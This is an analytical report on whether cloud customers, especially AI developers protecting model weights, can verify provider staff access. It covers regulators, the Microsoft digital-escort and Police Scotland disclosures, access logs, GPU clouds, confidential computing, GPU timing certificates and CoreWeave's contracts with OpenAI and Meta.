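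The authorities spent the first year mostly setting up the system. PwC Legal (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 they had established most of the joint teams that examine providers and drafted plans for 2026, and that by July they had taken no enforcement action against any designated provider. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December discussed extending supervision to AI developers and considered it likely in future. The officials gave no timetable, and Anthropic and OpenAI weren't on the list of designated providers.

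The UK started later, designating its first critical third parties from 13 July 2026. They are subsidiaries of four cloud providers, AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. In January, a parliamentary committee had called for major AI providers as well as cloud companies to be designated by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

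UK regulators can require scenario tests, incident reports, self-assessments and reviews by outside experts, as Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* describes. An expert review could be valuable evidence about staff access, because the regulator would decide what the expert examined. But the regime is mainly meant to keep financial services running, and the UK government limits oversight to services that the financial sector as a whole depends on. A server that an AI developer rents for its own model might be outside the regulators' remit even if it uses the same hypervisor as a bank's server.

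As of early December 2026, EU and UK regulators do not appear to have published findings about any provider's staff access. They signed an agreement in January to cooperate on supervising these providers, so evidence that one obtains may help the other. Customers may learn of a problem only if a regulator issues a public notice or the provider has to report an incident to them. Banks in both jurisdictions remain responsible for managing the risks of the cloud services they use.

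## What providers disclose and what they leave out

Customers learn most of what they know about a provider's staff from the provider itself. The table covers the usual kinds of disclosure.

| Disclosure | Who can check it | Does it bind the provider? | How an omission could come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages and design papers | Anyone can read them, but only insiders and invited reviewers can compare them with the systems | Usually only if the contract repeats the claim | A reader finds a conflicting document, or an employee talks |
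| Security questionnaires | The customer, by comparing the answers with audit reports | Only if the contract includes the answers | A follow-up question gets a different answer |
| Lists of subcontractors | Customers see the names, but not who used their access | EU and UK law requires notice of changes where personal data is involved | A subcontractor reports a breach |
| Security plans filed with governments | The government agency and an assessor | Yes, toward the agency, which can withdraw its approval | An inspection, a leak or a better question |
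| Incident notices | Often only the provider, and sometimes a regulator | Contracts and data-protection law require some notices | Stolen data turns up somewhere |
| Records of staff access | Customers see the entries, but not what is missing | Depends on the contract | A known access doesn't appear |

Competitors, researchers and former employees can read a provider's public pages and object to them. AWS's operator-access page therefore probably gets more scrutiny than anything AWS tells one customer in private. But a customer may need to read several pages together. For example, Microsoft has an "EU Data Boundary" for storing European customers' data, but its *Continuing data transfers that apply to all EU Data Boundary Services* explains that staff outside the boundary will access some of that data remotely.

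The best-known questionnaire is the Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Providers answer yes-or-no questions about their controls, can add comments, and often post the result in a public registry. This saves time, but a yes can mean very different things. A provider with no way to log in to its servers and one with 5,000 authorized administrators can both truthfully answer yes when asked whether only authorized staff have privileged access.

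Lists of subcontractors are more specific. Microsoft says that every company on its list could access customer or personal data, but that actual access is much less. The list therefore doesn't show which companies have accessed the data. Microsoft automatically notifies European and UK administrators of Microsoft 365, its office software, when the list changes. It says Azure customers, including developers who rent GPU servers, have to sign up for these notices.

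Incident notices depend on the provider detecting an incident and deciding that it has to notify customers. EU law requires a provider to tell its customer about a breach of personal data. That duty generally doesn't cover model weights, so a developer needs a contract clause that covers them.

### What Microsoft told the Pentagon

The US Defense Department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be citizens or permanent residents. For nearly a decade, Microsoft maintained the department's cloud systems partly with engineers in China and other countries, who worked through American "digital escorts" with security clearances. *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (Dudley and Burke, 2025) reported that the escorts often couldn't judge the instructions the engineers gave them remotely. An engineer who helped develop the system said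 the escorts would have no idea if a script with a name like "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious.

Microsoft said that it had disclosed the arrangement in its security plan and that the government had approved it. ProPublica, the American news organization that broke the story, then obtained the 125-page plan, dated 28 February 2025. Under the heading "Escorted Access", Microsoft had written that a screened operator would escort any "non-screened personnel" who asked for access. The plan didn't mention that these people included foreign engineers or that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing company.

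Nothing in that passage appears to be false, but an official who read it could easily have assumed it described an American engineer waiting for a background check.

Kratos, which Microsoft paid to assess its compliance, was one of two organizations that had a chance to notice the gap. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Kratos said that its work determines whether a company documents its controls accurately, but didn't say whether its assessors knew that the unscreened staff could be foreign. One former Microsoft employee, speaking anonymously, alleged that the company was paying for the outcome it wanted, which Kratos vehemently denied. Being paid by the company under assessment is still a conflict of interest, and it also exists in SOC 2 audits.

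The other was the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the department's IT agency, which reviewed and accepted the plan. When asked, the department didn't say whether anyone at DISA had understood who the engineers were. When ProPublica asked DISA for comment before publishing its first report, a spokesperson said "literally no one seems to know anything about this". John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, hadn't heard of the practice either, and called it a case of "not asking the perfect question".

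As Sherman says, a precise question would have exposed the practice, but customers can't be expected to guess every arrangement a provider might invent. They could have made a broader request, asking Microsoft to name every group of people whose instructions could reach the customers' systems, with their employers and countries. Microsoft would then have had to mention the engineers, refuse to answer, or give a false answer.

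Microsoft didn't directly answer ProPublica's questions about the plan. It said that it had monitored escorted sessions tightly, had other layers of protection, and had stopped using engineers in China for this work. This statement defends the practice's safety but doesn't explain why the plan left out the engineers' location. ProPublica described an opportunity for spying but didn't report any known theft.

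In August, the Pentagon sent Microsoft a "letter of concern" about a "breach of trust" and began investigating whether any of the China-based engineers had compromised national security, according to ProPublica. In September, it banned vendors from using personnel based in China and required them to keep a digital record of maintenance by foreign engineers (Nextgov, *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation*, 2025). The ban became law in December (Dudley and Burke, *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*, 2025).

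The new record is probably the most useful of these changes for anyone checking staff access. If an escort enters commands for somebody else, an ordinary log may correctly show the escort's account but not who decided what to do.

Journalists discovered the omission by investigating and talking to people who knew the system. Other customers could hardly have found it, because the Pentagon treats the contents of security plans as proprietary.

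A product may be approved even when reviewers notice gaps in its documentation. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that in 2024, federal reviewers of another large Microsoft cloud product complained of a "lack of proper detailed security documentation". They couldn't vouch for its security, but the government approved it anyway.

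### What Microsoft told the Scottish police

Police Scotland asked much better questions but still got incomplete answers. It was planning to move to Microsoft 365 with the Scottish Police Authority, the public body that signs its contracts. The Scottish Police Authority (2025) released the correspondence after a freedom-of-information request.

In October 2024, Police Scotland asked Microsoft for a map of where data travels in each application. It also asked which subcontractors handle the data, and requested copies of Microsoft's risk assessments for sending data abroad. Microsoft replied five weeks later, mostly with links and contract text. Police staff answered that they had already been through many of these documents without finding what they needed. In March 2025, Microsoft said its risk assessments and contracts with subcontractors were confidential.

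In April, Police Scotland asked Microsoft one question directly about staff access. The force wanted confirmation that changes made within the system don't let anyone see the data inside files. Microsoft replied by describing how it disguises personal identifiers in system logs, and didn't mention files.

Microsoft proposed contract wording confirming that it had completed the risk assessments, and it agreed that the chief constable could enforce the data-protection terms. This would have given the police an enforceable promise without the documents they needed to check it.

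On an earlier project, the Authority required Axon, a body-camera company, to show its agreements with subcontractors. It found that some were unsigned or older than the law they were supposed to satisfy. The Authority would have missed this if Axon had only confirmed that it had agreements.

The pages Microsoft sent were also incomplete. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft hides key data flow information in plain sight* reports that they suggested transfers to as many as 34 countries. Owen Sayers, an independent security consultant, searched the same Microsoft website using the filter "personnel" and found a page that its index didn't link to. He used this page and other Microsoft documents to count 148 subcontractors and 105 countries from which Microsoft's staff or contractors could access data remotely. Microsoft didn't dispute the figures on remote access.

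The figure of 105 counts places whose staff, according to a 2024 version of Microsoft's page, "may require limited remote access" while the data stays in Microsoft's data centers. The list doesn't show that anyone in a given country opened a police file. Sayers considers remote access equivalent to sending the data. For a customer worried about staff, the difference is small, because someone who can view a file remotely may be able to copy it.

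It isn't clear whether Microsoft hid the page deliberately. Sayers said it could just be bad presentation. The Authority told Computer Weekly that it knew about all the locations, but didn't answer when asked how long it had known. The longer list doesn't appear in the released correspondence or risk assessments.

Microsoft was more forthcoming about Azure. In earlier correspondence released by the Scottish Police Authority, Microsoft said that staff outside the UK would access Azure data remotely only with the customer's authorization. It also offered to amend the contract to cover where it stores and processes the data. A developer who rents Azure servers might get a better answer than the police got about Microsoft 365.

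The UK's data-protection regulator told the Authority that if a customer can't find out which subcontractors will handle its data, it should assume that all of those on the list will, and put safeguards in place accordingly. A developer can treat operators the same way and, if the provider won't say which groups can access a server, plan as if all of them can.

### What an empty access log shows

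Some providers show customers a record of staff access, such as AWS's CloudTrail entries or Google's Access Transparency. Microsoft's engineers must get the customer's approval through Lockbox before they access data. A log entry is fairly strong evidence that staff accessed data, because a provider has little reason to invent one, but the absence of entries is much weaker evidence that no access took place.

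A customer can't tell from an empty access log whether the provider's staff looked at its data. The log may be empty because nobody did, but the provider may also have decided not to record that kind of access. An operator may have used a route that the logging software doesn't cover, such as a server's management controller. The provider may also have suppressed the entry, perhaps because a court ordered it to keep the access secret.

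The Scottish Police Authority's risk assessment quotes Microsoft as stating that Lockbox doesn't protect against data requests from law enforcement. The assessment also cites Microsoft figures for the first half of 2024, when such requests forced the company to disclose enterprise cloud customers' content in 27 cases.

An empty log should reassure a customer only about the kinds of access the log records. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 1.5% chance that an operator saw its data during a repair last year, and a 0.5% chance that someone copied the data by a route that avoids the log. The log records 90% of accesses during repairs. If it is empty, the chance that an operator saw the data during a repair falls to about 0.15%. The chance of secret copying stays at about 0.5%, because the log would not have recorded it.

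A customer can test a provider's access log by triggering an access that should appear in it, for instance by asking support to view a file on a test account, and then checking for the entry. This doesn't test hidden access routes. An append-only log, like those that Apple and Google use for software, would let customers detect if an entry was later removed, but not if the provider never wrote it. To detect an access that was never logged, the customer needs a record from a system the provider doesn't control, such as the customer's own key service, which can log every request for the key that decrypts the model weights.

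### What providers could safely tell customers

Providers have good reasons not to disclose everything. Anything they tell thousands of customers will probably reach attackers too. A list of administrators' names shows attackers whom to bribe or deceive, and an attacker who knows what triggers an alarm can avoid setting it off. Contracts with subcontractors contain prices and other companies' secrets. Answering customers individually also takes up engineers' and lawyers' time, and a provider that passes support work between time zones may not know in advance who will fix a fault.

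But these reasons don't cover everything that Microsoft withheld. It had already put the countries with remote access on its public website, so leaving them out of its answer to the police protected nobody. Customers could receive the following details with little or no added risk:

- the groups of people who can send commands to the layers beneath a customer's servers, with their employers and countries, and whether they act through someone else's account
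- the approximate number of accounts with that power
- the kinds of staff access that the customer's log includes, the kinds it leaves out, and how soon entries appear
- the total number of times staff accessed customer data on that service in the past year, including accesses that customers' logs don't show
- the standard terms that subcontractors accept, without names or prices
- the date of any change to these answers

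Attackers could learn some of this from job advertisements anyway. If a detail seems too sensitive to share with every customer, the provider could show it to a few large ones under a confidentiality agreement like the one AWS uses for its SOC 2 reports.

The customer should also ask the provider to confirm in the contract that the list of groups is complete, and to report any change within a fixed time. Microsoft could defend its security plan by pointing to the passage on escorts. If it had also promised that the plan named every group with access, leaving out the engineers abroad would have breached the contract.

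## Hyperscalers and smaller GPU clouds compared

At a smaller GPU cloud, several companies besides the provider may be able to reach a customer's servers. Many GPU clouds rent their buildings, buy standard Nvidia servers and hire outside technicians, and some resell machines owned by others. The seven access routes to the developer's weights are the same as at a hyperscaler, but different people control them, and the customer has different evidence about each one.

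### Who can reach the servers

CoreWeave, one of the largest GPU clouds, rents space, power and cooling for its servers from colocation providers. It requires them to follow SOC 2 and ISO 27001 throughout their contracts. Its competitor Lambda (2025) reviews the SOC 2 reports of its data-center providers. Customers of either company therefore depend partly on how it interprets its providers' audits.

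The people who handle the hardware may not work for the provider. Lambda's *Security you can verify* says that its employees and "vetted partners" carry out its deployments. *CoreWeave*, a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, says that all of CoreWeave's data-center technicians are employees with a stake in the company. It also describes CoreWeave as one of the few GPU clouds that haven't added capacity by using someone else's GPUs. At the others, the provider that bills the customer may not own the server, and the owner may still be able to manage it.

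A small provider also has fewer people to divide the work among. A rule that two people must approve sensitive work is hard to follow overnight if only one engineer is on call. A single engineer may also have both kinds of access that DDRop requires.

### What bare metal removes and what it leaves

Bare-metal servers run without the provider's hypervisor, which removes one way for the provider to read a customer's memory. CoreWeave runs its Kubernetes clusters without a hypervisor, and Lambda's *Security posture* describes private clusters of bare-metal servers that each serve a single customer. Some GPU clouds keep the hypervisor even when they rent out whole machines. Nanos and colleagues give the examples of Nebius and Crusoe, which use virtual machines because they make it easier to resize storage, take backups and separate networks.

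CoreWeave has moved some of the hypervisor's work onto a network card that it controls. Each server in its Kubernetes service contains one of these cards, an Nvidia BlueField-3 data processing unit (DPU) with its own processors and Linux system. The card separates customers' networks and filters their traffic. It also handles booting over the network, so it helps determine which operating system the server loads.

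NVIDIA describes a "zero trust" way to run such cards on bare metal. The provider manages the card over a separate network, through the card's own management controller, and the card appears to the customer's server as a standard network card. The design treats the customer as the untrusted party, because the customer's server might attack the provider's network. The customer can't see what the card is running. Such a card can often read the server's memory directly unless the server's settings prevent it, so whoever controls the card's software may be able to reach the weights. AWS's Nitro cards raise the same concern.

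The provider may also supply the operating system. CoreWeave's managed service, for example, provides the operating-system image and the drivers. Customers choose when to install a new image and which driver version to use, but CoreWeave moves them to a supported version when an old one reaches the end of its life. The clusters also include CrowdStrike security software by default. Such software normally runs with high privileges, so a third company's code may be running on the machine that holds the weights. Customers can avoid some of this by renting CoreWeave's bare metal without its managed software.

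The management controller remains in every case. Nanos and colleagues report that some GPU clouds give customers direct access to it, which lets them fix their own servers but could also let one customer leave altered firmware for the next. CoreWeave blocks the server's operating system from reaching the controller and stops controllers from communicating with each other. These precautions protect against customers and intruders, but CoreWeave's own control systems still reach every controller.

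CoreWeave also checks signed measurements of each server's firmware before giving the server any work, according to the same review. This is a form of remote attestation in which CoreWeave, rather than the customer, is the verifier. Its public documentation doesn't appear to offer customers the signed measurements, so they probably can't repeat the check.

### Renting from strangers

Marketplaces rent out machines that belong to many different owners. One of them, Targon, treats the owners as anonymous and possibly hostile. Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, explain how Targon's operator, Manifold Labs, tries to keep them out:

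1. Targon prepares a new copy of its virtual-machine image and encrypts it with a new key. It stores the key with a key broker, together with the measurement that the image should produce.
2. The owner downloads the image and starts it as a confidential VM, using Intel's TDX.
3. A small program in the image sends a quote to the broker, which has Intel Trust Authority check it.
4. If the quote is valid and the measurement matches, the broker releases the key in a form that only this VM can use.
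5. About every 72 minutes, the VM has to answer a new nonce with a quote that also contains the GPU's attestation report. Servers that fail the check get no work.

This is more hardware evidence than CoreWeave publicly offers, probably because few people would put valuable data on a stranger's server without it. But outside validators, not customers, collect the evidence, and Targon's broker decides whether it is good enough. Customers therefore have to trust Manifold Labs for the image, the expected measurement and the verdict.

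Physical access is the bigger weakness. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), a design for protecting weights and other secrets on Kubernetes, treats the cloud's hypervisor and privileged staff as untrusted but assumes that whoever houses the hardware won't attack it physically. That assumption is reasonable for a guarded data center, but an anonymous owner who keeps a server in a garage has plenty of time to attach a device to its memory.

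Targon ties each VM to the internet address it first used, which makes it harder to copy the disk and start it elsewhere. A server's owner who extracted a signing key, as in the TEE.fail attack, could still send forged attestation quotes from the usual address, so a developer with valuable weights shouldn't rely on this arrangement. Patidar and colleagues work for Manifold Labs and Intel, which both benefit if customers consider it safe.

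### What GPU clouds publish

The table compares three GPU clouds and one marketplace. Other companies, such as Crusoe, Together AI, Vast.ai and RunPod, may publish more or less than these four. Customers can ask the provider about entries marked "not checked".

| | CoreWeave | Lambda | Nebius | Targon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | Bare metal | Bare metal in private clusters | Virtual machines | Confidential VMs on other owners' servers |
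| Audit reports and certificates | SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001, 27017 and 27018 (late 2026) | SOC 2 Type II (November 2025) | SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 and 27799 (October 2025) | Not checked |
| Public outside review | SemiAnalysis rating (late 2025) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Attestation for customers | Not found | Not checked | Not checked | Intel and Nvidia, through Targon's broker (July 2026) |
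| Statement on staff access | Access to data "only as needed for critical operations" (undated) | Customers can revoke Lambda's credentials (undated) | Staff permissions reviewed every six months (2024) | Hardware owners can't read the VM (July 2026) |
| Audit terms | Documents on request, written questions once a year (November 2024) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

The three GPU clouds look much like hyperscalers in the audit row, and customers get the reports on similar terms. CoreWeave offers its audit reports under a non-disclosure agreement through its *Trust Center*, and Nebius requires one for its SOC 2 report. Lambda's customers can request its latest penetration-test reports, which describe what outside testers found when they tried to break in, according to *Security Transparency Is One of Our Superpowers*.

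Customers need to check the scope of the smaller clouds' SOC 2 reports as carefully as they would at AWS. CoreWeave says its SOC 2 Type II report covers bare metal and its Kubernetes service, so a developer who keeps weights in CoreWeave's object storage should ask whether the report covers that too. Lambda's report covers availability and security, which includes the criteria on staff access, but Lambda doesn't list the separate confidentiality category. Nebius names Deloitte as its SOC 2 auditor, which should reduce the worry about unknown audit firms that the allegations against Delve raised.

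The statements on staff access are harder to compare. CoreWeave doesn't define "critical operations" where it uses the phrase, so a customer can't tell whether an ordinary repair would count. Lambda's offer is easier to test. A customer can revoke the credentials and ask Lambda's support staff to log in. If they succeed, the revocation didn't work. But a failed login doesn't rule out access through the management controller or other routes that don't use those credentials.

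Nebius wrote in *Key security principles*, a page from around 2024, that "It's impossible to use cloud services without trusting the provider." It was still obtaining its certificates at the time. On another old page, the company said that it ran background checks on all job candidates and automatically removed permissions when people left. Customers should ask whether these rules still apply.

CoreWeave's standard data-protection terms, the *Data Processing Addendum* (2024), require it to provide audit summaries and answer reasonable written questions. The main text doesn't give customers a right to inspect sites. Where the attached EU clauses apply, they allow audits, but the addendum covers only personal data, so it generally doesn't cover model weights.

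### An independent rating of CoreWeave

SemiAnalysis gives CoreWeave its "Platinum" rating and calls it the only GPU cloud with the security mentality of a hyperscaler. Nanos and colleagues report that CoreWeave controls its staff's access with a system called Teleport. Customers approve privileged access, and Teleport records sessions down to individual keystrokes. If this applies to every session on a customer's servers, it is a stronger control than any in CoreWeave's public statements on staff access.

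The reviewers tested CoreWeave's clusters themselves, but most of the review concerns speed, reliability and support. They don't explain how they checked the security controls, and some of the list reads like a description that CoreWeave supplied. The rating is therefore far more useful as an informed guide to what to ask about than as evidence that the controls work.

One complaint in the review gives it some support. Experienced users told SemiAnalysis that CoreWeave's restrictions were too tight, blocking common profiling tools and a standard way to run background programs. This is evidence that CoreWeave enforces its restrictions on customers, but the review contains no similar evidence that it enforces those on staff.

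### The same weights on two kinds of server

The developer from the earlier example could run the same encrypted weights in two places. One is a confidential VM at Google Cloud, with Intel TDX and an Nvidia GPU in confidential mode. The developer builds its own image and checks the TDX quote and the GPU report itself. The other is an ordinary bare-metal cluster at a GPU cloud that has a SOC 2 Type II report, supplies the operating system and offers no attestation.

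| Access route | Hyperscaler's confidential GPU machine | Ordinary bare-metal cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in to the server | **Checked by the customer:** the quote shows that TDX is on and debugging is off | **Vouched for by a third party:** auditors sample records of who got access |
| Administrative commands | **Checked by the customer:** a changed or copied machine can't get the key without passing the checks | **Vouched for by a third party:** auditors sample approvals |
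| New software or firmware | **Checked by the customer** for its own image, **vouched for by a third party** (Nvidia) for the GPU, **asserted by the provider** for the contents of Google's firmware | **Asserted by the provider** |
| Stored copies and backups | **Checked by the customer,** who holds the key | **Checked by the customer,** who holds the key |
| Debuggers and memory dumps | **Checked by the customer:** the quote covers the debug setting and the developer's image | **Asserted by the provider** |
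| Management controller | **Checked by the customer** for the GPU's confidential mode, which the GPU report shows | **Asserted by the provider** |
| Touching the hardware | **Vouched for by a third party** for entry to the building, **asserted by the provider** for what staff do inside | **Vouched for by a third party** for entry to the building, if the audit covers it, **asserted by the provider** for what staff do inside |

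The customer's checks in the middle column depend on Intel and Nvidia keeping their keys safe, and on nobody finding a new flaw in TDX. They also cover the time when the key is released better than the months afterward, but the developer can refuse to release the key if something looks wrong. On the bare-metal cluster, the developer has to decide whether to trust the provider before it has any evidence from the server itself.

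Encryption protects stored weights for less time on bare metal, although the table shows storage as equal. Once the developer sends the key to the server, the key and the decrypted weights both sit in ordinary memory. Storage systems can also make more copies than a customer expects. For example, Nanos and colleagues describe a CoreWeave cache that places stored data on the local drives of GPU servers across a cluster. Developers can ignore those copies if they encrypt the weights before uploading them, but should ask what happens to the copies if they rely on the provider's encryption.

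In the last row, the difference is how much work an attacker has to do. An attacker on the confidential machine's memory bus has to defeat TDX's encryption. Most ordinary servers have no comparable barrier, so a device on the bus could read the weights more easily. Asad and colleagues also point out that at AWS, Azure or Google, the company that runs the hypervisor usually houses the hardware too. A GPU cloud in a rented building partly separates these roles. The landlord's staff have physical access to the server but may have no passwords for it, while the GPU cloud's own technicians may have both physical access and passwords.

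The gap between the columns comes mostly from confidential computing, and much less from the provider's size. On an ordinary GPU server at AWS, NCC's review would support the claims about logins and administrative commands, but the customer could check little more than on bare metal. A GPU cloud, meanwhile, could turn on TDX and let customers run their own confidential VMs. NVIDIA says its HGX B200 and B300 systems support confidential computing across as many as eight GPUs, so some hardware in GPU clouds can already do this. A customer who rents the whole server could even supply the hypervisor.

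Some customers already choose providers on this basis. Google Cloud quotes the software company Vertebrae, which picked a confidential machine with an Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 because its customers needed signed evidence about both the processor and the GPU. Google can be expected to publish favorable quotations, but requiring signed evidence about both components is sensible for other customers too.

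### Identifying a GPU from its timing

Customers without attestation can still measure the hardware they have rented. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, June 2026) describes a method that needs no special privileges and no key from the chipmaker. It addresses the risk of a provider supplying a cheaper GPU, moving a job to another machine or misstating where the machine is.

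A GPU contains many processing units, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which take slightly different times to reach each part of the memory. The test program runs on one SM at a time and times a chain of memory reads. These timings form a map of the chip. A second program condenses the map into summary statistics and hashes them, along with the program's code and settings, into a certificate. Anyone can check the certificate later without a GPU.

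Alpay and Alpay tried the method on five rented GPUs:

- **Stability.** They measured an RTX 5090 once a minute for six hours while it was working at full load. The typical variation for an SM was 0.09 clock cycles, or about 0.025% of the average access time.
- **Telling chips apart.** They compared the RTX 5090, which has 170 SMs, with an RTX PRO 6000, which has 188. From the shape of the timings alone, a classifier assigned all 358 SMs to the right chip.
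- **Recognizing the model.** On an H200, the SMs split into two groups of 66, with a delay of 31 cycles for reaching the other group's memory. A B200, which consists of two joined chips, split into two groups of 74 with a delay of 30 cycles. An older V100 showed no split.

The perfect score in the second test is less impressive than it sounds, because the two chips are different products. A dishonest provider would more likely replace one B200 with another, but Alpay and Alpay didn't test two GPUs of the same model. They cite earlier research that told GPUs of the same model apart by other means.

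The location test uses the fact that signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 km per second. A computer at a known place contacts the rented machine and times the reply:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200,000 km/s

For the B200, the closest computer got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, so the machine was at most 79 km from it. Results from 168 computers together placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 false locations that Alpay and Alpay tried. An earlier test, which used fewer and more distant computers, couldn't rule out Reykjavik for a machine said to be in Sofia. A provider can make a machine seem farther away by delaying its replies, but can't make it seem closer unless another machine replies in its place.

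Alpay and Alpay argue that the timing map would expose such a stand-in, because another chip would have a different map. This works only if the measurements come from the GPU. They pass through the server's operating system and drivers, and a provider that controls those might be able to return numbers it recorded earlier. The hashes wouldn't reveal this, because they show only that nobody altered the summary afterwards. The customer also has to take the first map on the right machine. A later mismatch may also have an innocent cause, since CoreWeave and others replace faulty servers automatically.

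A topology certificate identifies hardware but doesn't detect operator access. An administrator can log in and copy the weights without changing the GPU's location or its map. Alpay and Alpay don't claim that the method detects this, and they say that attestation is stronger where the hardware supports it. The method is most useful on consumer GPUs rented through marketplaces, which often offer no attestation.

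### What AI developers say about cloud staff

AI developers have for some time treated cloud staff as a possible threat to their model weights. RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights recommended confidential computing while models run, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic developed the idea for inference in 2025. CoreWeave's named customers include Mistral, OpenAI and Cohere, which warns its own customers that infrastructure providers can read host memory.

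Google has put one of its own commercial models in a TEE. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes running Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an Nvidia H100 in Google Cloud, along with private test questions from outside evaluators. The aim was to keep the weights hidden from the evaluators and the questions hidden from Google. Each side checked the machine's attestation before uploading anything. A 2024 trial involving Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five sample questions.

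In the test, Google was willing to rely on attestation with one of its commercial models. But the model's weights were on Google's own servers, so the test doesn't show that a large developer would trust another company's data center. The evaluators did have to trust a cloud provider with an interest in seeing their questions.

Trask and colleagues say that the provider and the chipmaker would have to collude to break the protection, and that the provider couldn't recover the data by physically inspecting the memory. TEE.fail and DDRop contradict this.

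### Terms that large customers get

Asad and colleagues write that people who put valuable models on other companies' machines still protect them mainly by contract. Two such contracts are public because CoreWeave filed them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI dates from May 2025 and covers bare metal, and its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta dates from December 2023. Both protect everything the customer uploads, including model weights.

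| | CoreWeave's standard data terms | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When CoreWeave may access the data | To provide the service, or as the law requires | To provide the service, or as the law requires | Only as the law or an official demand requires, with written notice first |
| Subcontractors | 30 days' notice and a right to object | Meta must approve them | OpenAI must approve them for core parts of the service, except CoreWeave's affiliates |
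| How the customer can check | Documents, and written questions once a year | Reasonable requests for information | Information on request, and security tests of CoreWeave's systems |

OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave has much stricter terms on access than the others. It has no general exception for maintenance, so an engineer who opened OpenAI's files to fix a fault would probably breach it. CoreWeave must also tell OpenAI if an unauthorized party gets OpenAI's confidential information. This applies even when no personal data is involved, a case the ordinary breach-notice rules don't cover.

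The testing clause may be the most valuable term for checking staff access. It lets OpenAI look for weaknesses in CoreWeave's systems, including by trying to bypass their security. For instance, OpenAI could test whether someone on one server can reach another server's management controller. It must give CoreWeave the results and generally can't share them with anyone else, including other customers. The contract also restricts reverse engineering, which may limit how closely OpenAI can examine firmware.

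OpenAI could also recover more money than a customer on AWS's standard terms. The liability cap in its CoreWeave contract doesn't apply to willful misconduct or breaches of confidentiality. If CoreWeave breaches its confidentiality obligations and OpenAI's data gets out, the resulting losses count as direct damages, which makes them easier to claim. Liability for failing to meet the agreed security standards is capped, but the public version of the contract omits the amount. Under Meta's contract, breaches of the privacy and security sections don't count as breaches of confidentiality, so liability for them is capped.

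OpenAI had the bargaining power to ask for all this. By September 2025 it had committed $22.4 billion to CoreWeave, according to Nanos and colleagues. They also report that very large customers can reach the management controllers of their own servers through a restricted gateway, and that CoreWeave applies stricter rules on network sharing for customers with the highest security needs. Apple's arrangement with Google is another case of a large customer getting evidence that others can't.

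Under its contract with CoreWeave, OpenAI can request security beyond the agreed standards as a new feature. CoreWeave has to provide it, at cost plus a margin and on terms both sides accept, unless doing so is impracticable. OpenAI could use this clause to request attestation that OpenAI itself verifies. The public filing doesn't show whether it has, and it omits the exhibit on security standards, which is where any detailed rules about CoreWeave's staff would most likely be.

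A smaller developer negotiating with CoreWeave can point to the clauses in OpenAI's contract. CoreWeave could easily extend the limits on data access and the duty to report incidents to other customers, but it has much less reason to let a customer with 16 GPUs test its security by attacking its systems.
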